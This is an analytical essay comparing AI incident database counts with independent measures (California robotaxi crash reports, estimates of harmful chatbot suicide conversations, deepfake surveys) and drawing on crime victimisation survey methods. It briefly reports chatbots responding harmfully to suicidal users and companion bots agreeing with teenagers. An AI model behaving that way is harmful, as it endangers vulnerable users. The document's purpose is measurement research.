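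A country's first school deepfake case is national news, but the fiftieth may get only a paragraph in a local paper. If cases become less newsworthy as victims become more willing to talk, the number of records could stay flat or even fall. Atherton warned in Booth's article against letting present harms become "part of the background noise".

### Harms with no single event

Some harms would rarely be recorded as incidents even if every victim understood the AI and spoke freely. For example, a teenager might talk to a chatbot every night and gradually stop seeing her friends. Even if she told her parents, her doctor and a reporter, an AIID editor might find no event to record, because the harm can't be traced to a single conversation or date.

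Paeth and colleagues describe how hard it can be to date and count incidents. In the Dutch childcare benefits case, nobody knows exactly when the faulty algorithm came into use, and the harm had no clear end, since some children went into foster care. An editor could record the scandal as one incident or record a separate incident for each of the thousands of families harmed. The AI Incident Database (AIID) has a single entry for it.

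Other harms may be visible only across a large group. One AIID entry concerns a finding that YouTube recommended videos about election fraud disproportionately to people who already doubted the result. It is unclear whether any individual viewer was harmed, so there may be no victim to come forward.

These entries show that editors sometimes interpret "event" loosely. The OECD's definition is broader still, because it includes a "series of events". But a slow harm usually becomes news only after something like a study, a lawsuit or a death. The 14-year-old who died after his relationship with a Character.AI chatbot had been talking to it for months. Jiao and colleagues classified the case by its outcome, as a loss of life. If he had become isolated and unhappy but survived, the case would probably not have been entered in a database.

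## Database counts compared with independent measurements

To find out how much an AI incident database misses, researchers need a count of the same harm that does not come from the news. Such a count exists for self-driving car crashes. Crashes are also a useful baseline because people are rarely ashamed that a robotaxi hit them and can usually see what hit them. If AIID tracks crashes poorly, stigma and low AI awareness are unlikely to be the reason.

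### Self-driving car crashes in California

Any company that tests self-driving cars on California's public roads must report each collision to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days or face penalties. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the self-driving car incidents in AIID month by month. AIID had 0 to 4 incidents a month, while the DMV had 0 to 22 collisions.

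The two series barely move together. Their correlation was 0.123 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 means that they rise and fall in perfect step. The number of collisions in a month therefore accounts for only about 1.5% of the variation in AIID's count (0.123 squared). Because news coverage takes time, Abraham and colleagues also shifted the series against each other by up to six months. The correlation was highest at a delay of two months, but it was still only 0.199 and could be due to chance.

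With counts this small, even a well-behaved database would do badly on this test. Suppose that AIID recorded a random share $p$ of all collisions, and that the monthly number of collisions had mean $M$ and variance $V$. The expected correlation would be

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{pV}{pV + (1-p)M}}.$$

With invented but plausible values of 10 collisions a month, a standard deviation of 5 (so $V = 25$) and $p$ = 8%, the expected correlation is about 0.42. The fair benchmark is therefore nearer 0.4 than 1. AIID still fell well short of it, which suggests either that the share of collisions it records varies from month to month or that many of its incidents are not Californian collisions.

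Abraham and colleagues also sorted the months of each series into six risk phases, such as "rapid expansion", using the level and recent trend of the counts. The two series were in the same phase in 15.3% of months, but luck alone would have produced a match in 9.7%. Cohen's kappa is a statistic that removes the lucky matches:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.153 - 0.097}{1 - 0.097} \approx 0.062.$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. AIID had no incident in 54% of the months. Those months all fell into a phase called "no evidenced occurrence", which contained no DMV months, so the two series could have agreed in at most 46% of months. In the months when AIID did have an incident, the phases still matched only about a third of the time.

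The DMV and AIID counts moved in opposite directions after October 2023, when a Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged a pedestrian and the company suspended operations. Cruise's collisions in the DMV data fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. AIID's count for self-driving cars was slightly higher in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before. Abraham and colleagues attribute the increase to a burst of media coverage, though it was small enough to be chance.

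Some of the disagreement arises because the two sources cover different sets of events. The DMV reports come only from California, while AIID's incidents come from several jurisdictions. The DMV also receives reports of minor bumps that no newspaper would cover, while AIID includes near misses and software problems. One AIID entry from 2021 concerns allegations that Tesla misrepresented its driver-assistance software. AIID's severity labels do not help identify comparable incidents either. The labels in this dataset seem to measure an incident's impact on national security, and even well-known fatal crashes are not labeled "severe".

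The paper's dates are also inconsistent. Abraham and colleagues give the overlap as January 2019 to February 2025 and count 85 months, but that period has 74. A period of 85 months ending in February 2025 would start in February 2018. They also write that California had at least one collision in every month, which contradicts the monthly range of 0 to 22. The exact statistics therefore need checking, but adding or removing 11 months would probably not make such a weak match strong.

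Abraham and colleagues report totals that give a rough upper limit on AIID's coverage, though they do not calculate a coverage ratio. AIID had 75 self-driving car incidents from July 2014 to February 2025, and the DMV data contain 793 collision reports. If all 75 incidents had been separate collisions in California, AIID would have covered 9.5% of the reported collisions.

National data give a similar upper limit. In reports that operators must file with the US highway safety regulator, Mengesha and colleagues found 537 crashes in 2024 that involved injury or property damage. AIID never had more than four incidents in a month, so it can have had at most 48 that year, or 9% of the crashes in those reports. The limit may rise a little, because Atherton was still adding older cases in the summer of 2026, such as a February 2025 injury to a cyclist in San Francisco.

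AIID therefore misses at least nine in ten crashes on public roads that companies had to report by law. If it covered only a few per cent of cases of some other harm, that alone would not be a sign of stigma.

### Harmful conversations about suicide

Chatbot conversations about suicide happen in private, and no law requires anyone to count them. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that US users had 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. They compared these estimates with AIID's two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025.

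No company has published the number of harmful conversations, so they combined five inputs.

| Input | Value | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide | 140 million in January 2024, about 850 million in December 2025 | Straight lines fill the months between published figures |
| Share of those users in the US | About 18% | One share for both years |
| ChatGPT's share of chatbot web traffic | About 75%, falling to about 60% | Web visits stand in for users |
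| Users whose conversations show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% a week | OpenAI's figure for ChatGPT in October 2025, applied to all chatbots and both years |
| Undesired responses in such conversations | 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, 8% from October | OpenAI's results on "challenging" conversations |

For January 2024, the first three inputs give 140 million × 18% ÷ 75%, or about 34 million weekly users of all chatbots in the US. Each week, 0.15% of these users is about 50,000 people, and 60% of that is about 30,000 harmful conversations. Adding up the months gives 2.4 million harmful conversations out of 4 million on the subject in 2024, and 4 million out of 12 million in 2025.

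The last input, the 60% failure rate, probably matters most, because OpenAI measured it on difficult conversations and its models may fail far fewer ordinary ones. If the true rate were 30%, the estimate for 2024 would halve to 1.2 million. Other errors make the estimate too low. It covers only explicit planning or intent, while Mengesha and colleagues also asked about milder suicidal thoughts and self-harm. One person may also have several such conversations in a week. Companion chatbots, which are popular with teenagers and tend to agree with their users, may behave worse than ChatGPT.

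Mengesha and colleagues rate their confidence as medium and say their estimates could be off by a factor of two in either direction. The true error may be larger, but even if the estimate for 2024 were ten times too high, there would still have been 240,000 harmful conversations.

Both AIID matches for 2024, however, are about people who died by suicide, while the estimate covers any conversation in which a chatbot responded badly, whether or not the user came to harm. The ratio of 2 to 2.4 million, about one in a million, therefore compares deaths with conversations. A fair ratio would require estimating how many suicides and injuries chatbots contributed to, which is much harder because a death usually has several causes.

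Counting the conversations behind each entry doesn't solve the problem. The 12 entries for 2025 represent an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 conversations, which would give a ratio of 0.25% to 2.8%, hundreds or thousands of times higher than the 0.0003% from counting entries. Much of that estimate comes from an entry about OpenAI's statement on suicidal users, and the ratio's denominator relies on what seems to be the same statement. If so, the ratio would partly compare OpenAI's figures with themselves rather than with an independent measurement.

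### Sexual deepfakes

AIID's entries on sexual deepfakes are easier to count. Atherton placed 12 of the 148 entries from May to July 2026 in a group for sexual abuse and intimate images. He named ten in his roundup of 108 entries that February, and judging by the titles, the full list includes at least three more. Together these are about 25 of 256 entries, or a tenth. The newest entry on AIID's front page in mid-November was number 1828, so the same share of the whole collection would be about 180 entries. This is a rough guess, because the share was probably smaller in earlier years, when the tools for making such images were poor.

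Surveys find far more victims than incident databases do. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), 2.2% of more than 16,000 people surveyed in ten countries said that someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent. That is about 350 people, roughly twice the estimated number of AIID entries worldwide. In a country with 50 million adults, the same rate would mean 1.1 million victims. UNICEF's estimate of 1.2 million children in 11 countries suggests a similar scale.

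These figures can't be used to calculate a coverage ratio because the 180 entries cover all countries and years, while UNICEF's figure covers one year in 11 countries, and an entry may represent one victim or hundreds. To calculate a fair ratio for UNICEF's figure, someone would have to find the AIID entries from those countries and that year and count the children in each.

A map of school cases comes closer to a common unit. Indicator's *More than 640 students have been targeted by AI nudifiers* maps 88 publicly reported cases in 28 countries in which someone used AI to "undress" girls and young women. Many of the news stories don't say how many students were affected, so the total of 640 is too low even for the cases on the map.

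According to the website Vucense, the research organisation RAND surveyed US school principals rather than students and found that 13% reported bullying with AI deepfakes during the two school years from 2023 to 2025. That would be about 13,000 of the roughly 100,000 US public schools. Even if all 88 of Indicator's cases had happened in the US, they would be 0.7% of that number.

But RAND asked about every kind of deepfake bullying, including fakes with no sexual content. If a tenth of the affected schools had a sexual case, there would be 1,300 such schools, and the ceiling on coverage would rise to about 7%, not far below the one for car crashes. Coverage of school deepfakes could therefore look very low or ordinary, depending on the share of cases that were sexual.

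### Which harms have a fair ratio

Mengesha and colleagues provide two more comparisons. For US residents who lost money to investment scams that used deepfakes, AIID had 21 matching entries for 2025, while the FBI received about 4,400 complaints of investment fraud that mentioned AI, with losses of $632 million. For wrongful arrests after a facial recognition match, AIID had six matching entries for 2024, while a list by the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group, had two cases for that year.

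Dividing six by two would give a coverage ratio of 300%. The list, much like AIID's entries, comes from lawsuits and press reports, so it cannot be used to estimate the total number of wrongful arrests. No authority publishes a full count of how often state and local police run facial recognition searches.

The table leaves the ratio empty where the numbers do not measure the same thing.

| Harm and unit | Place and period | AIID entries | Independent figure | Coverage ratio | Quality of the comparison |
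|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car crashes: entries and collision reports | California, to February 2025 | At most 75 | 793 (Abraham and colleagues) | At most 9.5% | Fair as a ceiling; AIID's 75 include other places and events that are not crashes |
| Self-driving car crashes: entries and crash reports | US, 2024 | At most 48 | 537 (Mengesha and colleagues) | At most 9% | Fair as a ceiling; some crashes may have several reports |
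| Deepfake investment scams: entries and complaints | US, 2025 | 21 | About 4,400 (Mengesha and colleagues) | About 0.5% of complaints | Weak; complaints mention AI but not always deepfakes, and omit silent victims |
| Harmful chatbot conversations: entries, mostly on deaths, and conversations | US, 2024 | 2 | 2.4 million (Mengesha and colleagues) | | Units differ |
| Harmful chatbot conversations: entries of several kinds and conversations | US, 2025 | 12 | 4 million (Mengesha and colleagues) | | Units differ; sources overlap |
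| Wrongful arrests after a face match: entries and people | US, 2024 | 6 | No estimate of the total | | No denominator |
| Sexual deepfakes of children: entries and children | 11 countries, one year | No matched count | 1.2 million (UNICEF) | | No numerator |
| Sexual deepfakes of survey respondents: entries and people | Ten countries, no fixed period | No matched count | 2.2% of respondents (*International AI Safety Report 2026*) | | No numerator |

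Only three rows have a ratio. Sexual deepfakes and conversations about suicide, probably the most stigmatised harms in the table, have none. These harms involve millions of victims or conversations but have a few hundred database entries at most, so the share with their own entry must be tiny. The table can't show whether that share is ten times or ten thousand times smaller than the share for crashes.

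AIID appears to cover a much smaller share of scams than of crashes, at 0.5% compared with at most about 9%. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because the crash figure is an upper limit. All 4,400 scam complaints to the FBI mentioned AI, so these cases had already passed two of the six filters, attribution and disclosure. Those missing from AIID were lost later, when no journalist or contributor picked them up. Shame could still matter at that point, because a person may tell the FBI in confidence but refuse to talk to a newspaper.

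Adding the victims who never complained would lower the ratio for scams further. If only 4.8% complained, as in the older surveys of consumer fraud, the 4,400 complaints would represent about 92,000 victims, and the coverage ratio would fall to about 0.02%. That twentyfold drop would reflect shame along with every other reason for not complaining.

### Other reasons for low coverage

A harm can have low coverage just because it is common and newspapers have limited space. Suppose the press covers 20 cases of each harm a year. Coverage would be 4% for 500 crashes but 0.04% for 50,000 deepfake scams, even if every victim were willing to talk to a reporter. Mengesha and colleagues argue that sexual deepfakes are too widespread for individual incident reports to capture, and that surveys and platform data are needed instead.

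Most victims are also not famous, which makes them less newsworthy. In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) identified 24,105 AI-made sexual images and videos of real people on the anonymous forum 4chan. Non-celebrities made up 55.8% of the targets, compared with 4.7% in earlier studies. Cui and colleagues interpret this as a shift towards people the users know. Some of the change may come from the difference in sources, because the earlier studies covered dedicated websites and collections of AI models, while forum users can ask for images of anyone.

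Grouping many cases into one entry can also lower coverage. The OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) is a single AIM entry covering about 3 million images that the chatbot Grok generated in less than two weeks, about 23,000 of them likely showing minors. AIID also has one entry for the episode. One incident on the AI Incident Database's *Synthetic media creators* page covers South Korea's surge of sexual deepfakes, and another on its *Victims of deepfake child abuse* page covers students and teachers at several Australian schools.

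If ten entries cover 1,000 of 100,000 victims, coverage is 0.01% by entries but 1% by victims. Grouping victims into one entry therefore makes coverage look worst for harms that come in large batches, as sexual deepfakes often do and some scams do too. An AIID entry from November 2026 covers more than 20,000 people whom a Taiwanese romance scam ring allegedly defrauded with voice-changing software. A crash normally gets its own entry, so crashes look better covered than they would if databases grouped them by company or city.

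Privacy is a further reason, because a sexual deepfake may never leave the computer of the man who made it, whereas a robotaxi crashes in the street in front of witnesses with phones. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), a study of downloadable AI models that imitate particular people, found almost 35,000 of them on public sites, where they had been downloaded nearly 15 million times. Of more than 2,000 that the researchers examined in detail, 96% targeted women. The researchers add that many people with bad intentions may keep such models on their own computers or share them privately. A woman who never learns that the images exist can't report them, even if there is little stigma.

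Stigma would lower coverage of sexual deepfakes relative to crashes, but so would all four of the other explanations. The low coverage is therefore compatible with stigma having a large effect, a small effect or none.

### An experiment that could separate the causes

Banks sometimes learn that customers have fallen for a voice-cloning scam without the customers reporting it, for example because police seize the scammers' recordings. That would give researchers a list of victims that does not depend on who came forward. The bank could send all of them a letter with the same security advice and reporting instructions. The letter would also tell a random half that the voice on the phone was made with AI. It would tell a separately chosen random half that such scams fool careful people and that nobody will blame them. The researchers would then ask all the customers whom they had told, and check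 police records, news stories and incident databases for their cases.

Because the letters would be assigned at random, the groups would not differ systematically in how much they had lost, how newsworthy their cases were or how private the scam was. The researchers would have to count victims rather than entries, because grouping several victims into one entry could distort the result. Any difference in reporting beyond chance between customers who learned about the AI and those who did not would show the effect of that knowledge. Comparing customers who received the reassurance with those who did not would show the effect of the reassurance. If it made no difference, that might be because it had not reduced shame, so the researchers should measure shame too.

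Database entries would be too rare to serve as the main outcome. Suppose 0.1% of victims normally end up in a database and the reassurance doubles this to 0.2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers would need about 23,500 victims in each group. Detecting a rise in disclosure to the police from 20% to 25% would take only about 1,100 in each. The researchers could then estimate separately how often a case known to the police becomes a news story and a database entry.

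A platform that removes sexual deepfakes could run a similar experiment. It should tell every victim that the images exist and are fake, so it could vary only what it says about blame. This would measure how stigma affects disclosure.

Neither Abraham and colleagues nor Mengesha and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind. Their comparisons measure how much the database counts differ from other sources, but not how much of that difference comes from stigma or low awareness.

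## What crime victimisation surveys show about silent victims

Police records, like AI incident databases, include only the incidents that somebody noticed, reported and wrote down. The Swiss botanist Alphonse de Candolle raised this problem around 1830, soon after France published the first national court statistics (Buil-Gil, Trajtenberg and Aebi, 2025, *Measuring Cybercrime and Cyberdeviance in Surveys*). Criminologists call the crimes missing from official records the "dark figure".

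In 1965 a US presidential commission on law enforcement sponsored the first survey designed to measure crime by asking victims. Interviewers questioned people in about 10,000 households, and the commission's 1967 report compared their answers with police statistics. Burglary was about three times as common in the survey as in the police figures, rape more than three and a half times, and robbery only about one and a half times. The police figures therefore understated rape far more than robbery, so they gave the wrong proportions as well as the wrong total.

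Those results led to the National Crime Victimization Survey (NCVS), which Langton, Planty and Lynch (2017) describe as a key source of American crime data since 1973. Its British counterpart began in 1982 and is now called the Crime Survey for England and Wales. In both surveys, interviewers ask a random sample of people what has happened to them and then whether the police found out.

Francis and Walby (2025), in *Conflicting trends in violent crime measured by police recorded crime*, argue that every source has its own dark figure of missed crimes, because people keep crimes from interviewers as well as from the police, and the police know of some victims whom no interviewer meets. Francis and Walby therefore argue against calculating the dark figure by subtracting the police count from the survey estimate. The surveys of deepfakes and fraud in earlier sections have the same problem, so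 they are better seen as a second incomplete count than as the truth.

### How often the police find out

*Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen, 2025) reports that American police learned of about 48% of violent crimes in 2024. Buil-Gil and colleagues' figures for England and Wales are older but include online crime.

| Crime | Place and period | Share reported |
|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicle theft | US, 2024 | 75% |
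| Robbery | US, 2024 | 73% |
| Violence | England and Wales, 2019–20 | 49% |
| All violent crime | US, 2024 | 48% |
| Rape or sexual assault | US, 2024 | 24% |
| Fraud committed online | England and Wales, 2019–20 | 13% |
| Computer misuse, such as viruses and hacking | England and Wales, 2019–20 | 4% |

In the US, a robbery is three times as likely as a sexual assault to be reported to police. The share of online fraud reported is close to the 13.7% of Australian fraud victims who made an official report in 2025. All the American shares include crimes reported by witnesses, relatives or school officials, so victims themselves report less often than the table suggests.

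The estimated share of sexual assaults reported to police is unstable. It fell from 46% in 2023 to 24% in 2024, while the share for robbery rose from 42% to 73%. Victims' habits are unlikely to have changed that much in a year. The 2024 estimates come from half the usual sample, in which only about 150 people would have described a rape or sexual assault. The percentages also count assaults rather than people, so one woman who describes several unreported assaults can shift the percentage. A longer period gives a steadier figure. ICPSR's *Three decades of NCVS data show a recent drop in reporting*, a summary from an American data archive, estimates that roughly 70% of sexual violence against women and girls went unreported over 30 years.

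Tapp and Coen write that victims may not report a crime to the police because they fear reprisal, don't want to get the offender into trouble, doubt that the police would or could help, or consider the crime a personal matter or too trivial. Shame is not on this list, though an ashamed victim might well say that the matter was personal. To measure how much shame matters, researchers need to offer it as a separate answer in the questionnaire.

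The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) reported in 2021 that about one in six women who had been raped or sexually assaulted by penetration since the age of 16 had told the police. Among victims who had told somebody else but not the police, about 40% gave embarrassment as a reason, 38% did not think the police could help, and 34% thought reporting would be humiliating. In the Australian survey, only 16% of fraud victims who did not report said they were ashamed or embarrassed. The two surveys differ in country, wording and method, but the gap is what one would expect if stigma deters victims of some harms from reporting much more than it deters victims of others.

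### Private answers

A person may not want to describe an assault aloud, especially if the offender is in the next room. Interviewers in England and Wales therefore ask some questions face to face but let respondents type their answers about domestic abuse on a screen the interviewer cannot see.

Because the same people answer both sets of questions, researchers can compare the results directly. Francis and Walby collect several such comparisons. In data from 2001/02, the rate of domestic violence was five times as high in the private module as in the interview. The ratio was 3.8 in 2011/12, 8.0 in an ONS analysis of 2016/17, and 2.1 in the most recent comparison they cite.

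Privacy explains only part of the difference. The private module covers a broader range of abuse, including threats and stalking, and its questions avoid the word "crime". Some people may type yes because the question fits their experience better. The wide spread of the ratios also suggests the researchers matched the two definitions differently. Still, even at the smallest ratio, the face-to-face interview missed half of the victims whom the private questions found.

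The private module collects poor information on how many times each victim was attacked. Francis and Walby would like to use private answers for all violence but keep the interview's detailed incident form.

### Questions that describe what happened

Someone who applies the word "rape" only to attacks by strangers may answer no when an interviewer asks whether they have been raped. A behaviourally specific question describes the act instead. In *The Sexual Victimization of College Women*, Fisher, Cullen and Turner (2000) tested how much the wording matters by comparing two 1997 telephone surveys of American college students.

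In the main survey, interviewers asked 4,446 women a series of questions about specific acts. For example, they asked whether anyone had made the women have sexual intercourse by using force or threatening harm, and then defined intercourse in plain anatomical terms. In the comparison survey, interviewers asked a similar number of women the questions from the National Crime Victimization Survey (NCVS). The interviewers first asked whether the respondent had been attacked or threatened, then gave short cues such as "with any weapon" and "rape, attempted rape, or other types of sexual attack".

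In both surveys, when a woman answered yes, the interviewer went on to a detailed incident report, and the researchers classified the event from the answers in that report. They counted 1.7% of women in the main survey (about 75) as victims of a completed rape since the start of the academic year, compared with 0.16% (seven) in the other. For attempted rape, the shares were 1.1% and 0.18%.

Wording probably explains much of this tenfold gap, but the surveys also differed in their introductions. Interviewers in the main survey told the women that they would ask about unwanted sexual experiences, that the person responsible might be a boyfriend or a professor, and that women do not always report such things. The other survey was about crime. A follow-up article, *Effects of Survey Question Wording on Rape Estimates* (2009), acknowledges that women in the crime survey may have mentioned only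 what they considered criminal. It concludes that describing acts is a step forward but "not a panacea".

The Bureau of Justice Statistics ran a much larger test in 2024, while replacing its NCVS questionnaire. It randomly assigned half the sampled households in each area to the old version and half to a new one with reorganised questions and different cues. Newsroom America's *Justice Department Releases First Victimization Estimates From Redesigned National Crime Victimization Survey* (2026) reported the release of the results in October 2026. The next table combines the old estimates from Tapp and Coen with the new ones from Truman and Tapp's *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025* (2026).

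| Crime in 2024 | Old questionnaire | New questionnaire | Difference | Share reported to police |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rape or sexual assault | 560,890 | 910,530 | +62% | 24% |
| Motor vehicle theft | 841,120 | 1,190,520 | +42% | 75% |
| Simple assault | 4,126,640 | 5,372,740 | +30% | 40% |
| Robbery | 642,150 | 626,420 | −2% | 73% |
| Aggravated assault | 1,341,950 | 1,297,010 | −3% | 69% |

The crime analyst Jeff Asher noticed that the gaps were generally larger for crimes that more often go unreported (Asher (2026), in *The National Crime Victimization Survey For 2025 Is Out*). Four of the five rows fit this pattern. The exception is motor vehicle theft, which victims mostly report, yet the new estimate is 42% higher. So the new questions do more than get people to disclose crimes that embarrass them. They may also help people remember all sorts of crime, or lead them to include events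 that the old questions excluded.

The new estimate for rape and sexual assault also has a margin of error of about 271,000. The old estimate falls outside that range but has its own margin of error, so chance could explain part of the difference.

The change of questionnaire makes the trend easy to misread. The preliminary estimate for 2025 is 804,180 rapes and sexual assaults. This is 43% higher than the 2024 estimate from the old questionnaire but 12% lower than the 2024 estimate from the new one, and the 12% difference is small enough to be due to chance.

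### Keeping events in the right period

People often remember an old event as more recent than it was, an error that survey researchers call telescoping. Suppose 100 people in a sample were defrauded in the past six months and another 100 in the six months before that. If a fifth of the second group mistakenly date the fraud to the past six months, the survey will count 120 victims for that period instead of 100.

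John Neter and Joseph Waksberg showed the problem in 1964 with American homeowners, who reported considerably more spending on repairs when nothing marked the start of the period they were asked about. Their remedy was bounded recall, in which an interviewer visits twice and, the second time, asks only about events since the first visit, using the earlier answers to catch repeats. The NCVS can do the same because it interviews each household every six months for three and a half years.

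A survey with a single interview can use a memorable date instead. Fisher and colleagues asked about events "since school began in fall 1996", which gave an average period of 6.9 months. Students are more likely to remember whether something happened before or after the start of the academic year than whether it happened exactly seven months ago.

Some people drop out of surveys that interview them repeatedly. The National Research Council's *Estimating the Incidence of Rape and Sexual Assault* (2014), an expert review of the NCVS, found that young people and women not living with a partner took part in fewer of the interviews. Both groups face a higher risk of sexual assault. Because bounding depends on repeated interviews, it can reduce the error from misdated incidents while increasing the error from missed interviews.

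AI harms are also hard to date, because a victim may not discover a fake image until the year after someone made it. If one researcher counts cases by when the image was made and another by when the victim discovered it, they will get different yearly totals from the same victims.

### Interviews with people already known to be victims

Private answers and better wording produce higher estimates, but these aren't necessarily more accurate. A reverse record check is a firmer test of accuracy. Researchers interview victims named in police files, using the ordinary questionnaire, and count how many mention the recorded crime.

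The best-known check took place in San Jose, California, in 1971. Interviewers looked for 620 people listed as victims in police files and reached 394 of them. In his 1972 report on the study, Anthony Turner found that 74% of those interviewed mentioned the crime, but the share varied greatly by type of crime.

| Crime in the police file | Share of victims who mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Burglary | 90% |
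| Larceny (theft) | 81% |
| Robbery | 76% |
| Rape | 67% |
| Assault | 48% |

The relationship to the offender made an even bigger difference. Victims of violence told interviewers about 76% of the crimes by strangers, 57% of those by people they knew and 22% of those by relatives. The police knew about all of these crimes, so the victims had not kept them entirely secret. Some may have felt ashamed or afraid to repeat the story with family nearby, some may have forgotten, and others may not have thought a fight with a brother was the sort of crime the interviewer meant.

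A reverse record check can estimate how much a survey misses only among victims who are already on record. People who never told the police would probably hide the crime from an interviewer even more often. The interviewers also failed to reach more than a third of the people on the San Jose list, and those they missed may have differed from those they reached.

Even so, the San Jose figures show that people can under-report some crimes more than others in surveys too. If burglary and assault had been equally common, this survey would have made burglary look nearly twice as common. A survey of AI harms could similarly find most of the people who lost money to a stranger but few of those whose former partner made a sexual deepfake of them.

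### Victims who do not call it a crime

In the 1980s the American psychologist Mary Koss drew attention to women who described an experience that met the legal definition of rape but did not regard themselves as rape victims. In her team's survey of students at 32 US colleges and universities, published in 1987, only 27% of the women whose answers met that definition called their experience rape. Researchers now call the others unacknowledged victims.

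Laura Wilson and Katherine Miller's 2016 meta-analysis combined 28 later studies of 5,917 women and found that an average of 60.4% of rape victims were unacknowledged. The studies varied widely, but the average is consistent with Fisher and colleagues' survey, where the women regarded a little under half of the completed rapes as rape and were unsure about a few more. If every unacknowledged victim answered no to a question about "rape" and yes to a description of the act, the first question would identify about 40% of the victims identified by the second.

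Critics objected that the researchers were overruling the women they interviewed. Neil Gilbert, a professor of social welfare, made this argument against Koss in the early 1990s and criticised a vaguely worded survey question about sex after a man had given the woman alcohol or drugs. That criticism was fair, because the question could cover a woman who drank and consented, and Koss and her colleagues later reworded it. The broader objection is weaker, because a man whose employer illegally withholds his wages has lost the money whether or not he calls it theft. The same reasoning applies to a woman who was forced to have sex but doesn't call it rape.

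Victims avoid the label because of both stigma and a lack of knowledge. The foreword to Fisher and colleagues' report mentions embarrassment, self-blame, an unclear understanding of the legal definition and reluctance to think of an acquaintance as a rapist. Several of these can affect a woman at once, so the number of unacknowledged victims is not a measure of legal literacy alone or of shame alone.

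People who do not recognise AI seem at first to resemble crime victims who do not call their experience a crime. Both can describe what happened to them but do not use the term that would get it recorded in a database. How far the comparison holds depends on what the people who do not recognise AI know.

If a woman describes forced sex but doesn't call it rape, a researcher can still classify it as rape because her account contains every fact the definition requires. But a job applicant whose employer never mentioned its screening software can't report that the software was used, however the question is worded.

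Victims of cloned voices can give partial evidence that AI was used. A father can report that the caller sounded exactly like his son and that his son had made no such call, which makes AI more likely without proving it. A researcher would do better to record such clues and estimate the probability of AI use than to classify the case as yes or no.

The parallel with unacknowledged victims works best for sexual deepfakes, because a victim who has seen the image can describe it as a fake even if she has never heard the word "deepfake". It is a good model for victims who know little about AI, but a poor one for victims who cannot tell that AI was involved.

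### What the surveys miss

Interviewers for the two national surveys visit private homes. In England and Wales, this leaves out people in prisons, care homes, hostels and domestic violence refuges, whom Francis and Walby expect to suffer more violence than average. The main survey there also omits children under 16, though a separate one covers ages 10 to 15. The American survey includes student dormitories and children aged 12 and over, but not prisons, hospitals or military bases. An AI harm survey built the same way would miss prisoners whom algorithms rate as dangerous and homeless people whom algorithms rank for housing.

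Many eligible people don't take part in victimisation surveys. The response rate in England and Wales was around 73% before 2017/18 and fell to 42% in 2022/23, with 32% in London. In the US, 60% of eligible households took part in 2024 and 53% in 2025. Since 78% of the eligible people in those households gave an interview in 2025, interviewers heard from roughly 41% of all eligible people.

Statisticians disagree about how much lower response rates harm survey data. The ONS maintains that they have not substantially harmed the quality of its own data. It cites research that compared people who answered the door at the first visit with people who took several visits to reach, using the second group as a stand-in for those who never answer. Francis and Walby reply that people who never answer may differ from those who eventually do, because they may be more likely to have poor health, speak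 little English or distrust officials. The survey's weights, which rely on things like the type of neighbourhood, cannot fully correct for such differences. Their argument seems sound, but it does not establish how large the error is.

Some victims who take part in surveys hide what happened. The National Research Council's panel thought that a respondent who doesn't want to discuss a sexual assault is more likely to deny it than to refuse the question. The survey then counts the respondent as someone who wasn't assaulted instead of recording a missing answer, so response rates can't reveal the omission.

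The surveys also cap the number of repeated crimes counted for each victim. Without a cap, one respondent who reports hundreds of attacks could change a national estimate. But if a woman's partner attacks her every week for a year, the 52 attacks may count as only 12 in England and Wales, where the cap for violence is usually between 8 and 12, and as 10 in the United States. Earlier British estimates used a cap of five, and when researchers removed it from the 2011/12 data, the estimates rose by 60% for violent crime and 70% for domestic violence.

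American statisticians have struggled with the same choice. Until 2011 the NCVS left out series of six or more similar crimes that a victim could not describe separately. When the Bureau of Justice Statistics began counting up to ten crimes in each series, its estimate of rape and sexual assault rose by 55% and became more volatile from year to year. AI harms can also be repeated. A former partner may post new fakes every week, or a user may have a harmful conversation with a chatbot every night. Researchers can limit the problem by publishing the number of victims next to the number of events.

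The National Research Council's panel concluded in 2014 that the NCVS was probably undercounting rape and sexual assault. It named four barriers:

- The sample design was inefficient for such rare events.
- The questions came in a survey about crime, which may have discouraged people who did not think of their experience as one.
- Respondents had too little privacy.
- Key words such as "rape" were ambiguous.

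Only the last of these was easy to fix within the existing survey. The panel recommended a separate survey with a neutral setting, such as health, and questions that describe specific acts. It did not name any existing survey as the standard, because the alternatives differed in definitions, populations and methods. The same restraint would be sensible when two surveys of AI harms disagree and one gives a more alarming number. The Bureau of Justice Statistics paid for a pilot test of new methods, reported by Cantor, Steiger and colleagues (2021), before it introduced the new main questionnaire.

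In England and Wales, the survey's estimate of violent crime has fallen below the police count. For 2022/23, the survey estimated 998,038 violent crimes, while the police recorded 2,113,383. Dividing the police count by the survey estimate would give a coverage ratio of 212%. The police count is higher partly because it includes stalking, harassment and crimes against children. Police also record more of the crime reported to them than they used to. Inspectors found that forces properly recorded only about 67% of reported violence in 2014, while a 2024 review put accuracy for all crime at about 92%. Francis and Walby conclude that the survey always underestimated violence, and that better police recording exposed this.

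### Five questions for a survey of AI harms

In their Australian study of online child abuse, Cubitt and colleagues asked about the harm before they asked about AI. The draft below uses the same order for other harms. Adults would answer it on their own phone or on a computer that the interviewer cannot see. The invitation would describe a survey of everyday experiences, so that it does not attract only people who have strong opinions about AI or who think of themselves as victims.

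The first question concerns sexual images.

> Since 1 January, have you found out that someone made, showed or shared a sexual picture or video that looks like you, without your agreement? Please include fakes, and pictures you have heard about but not seen.

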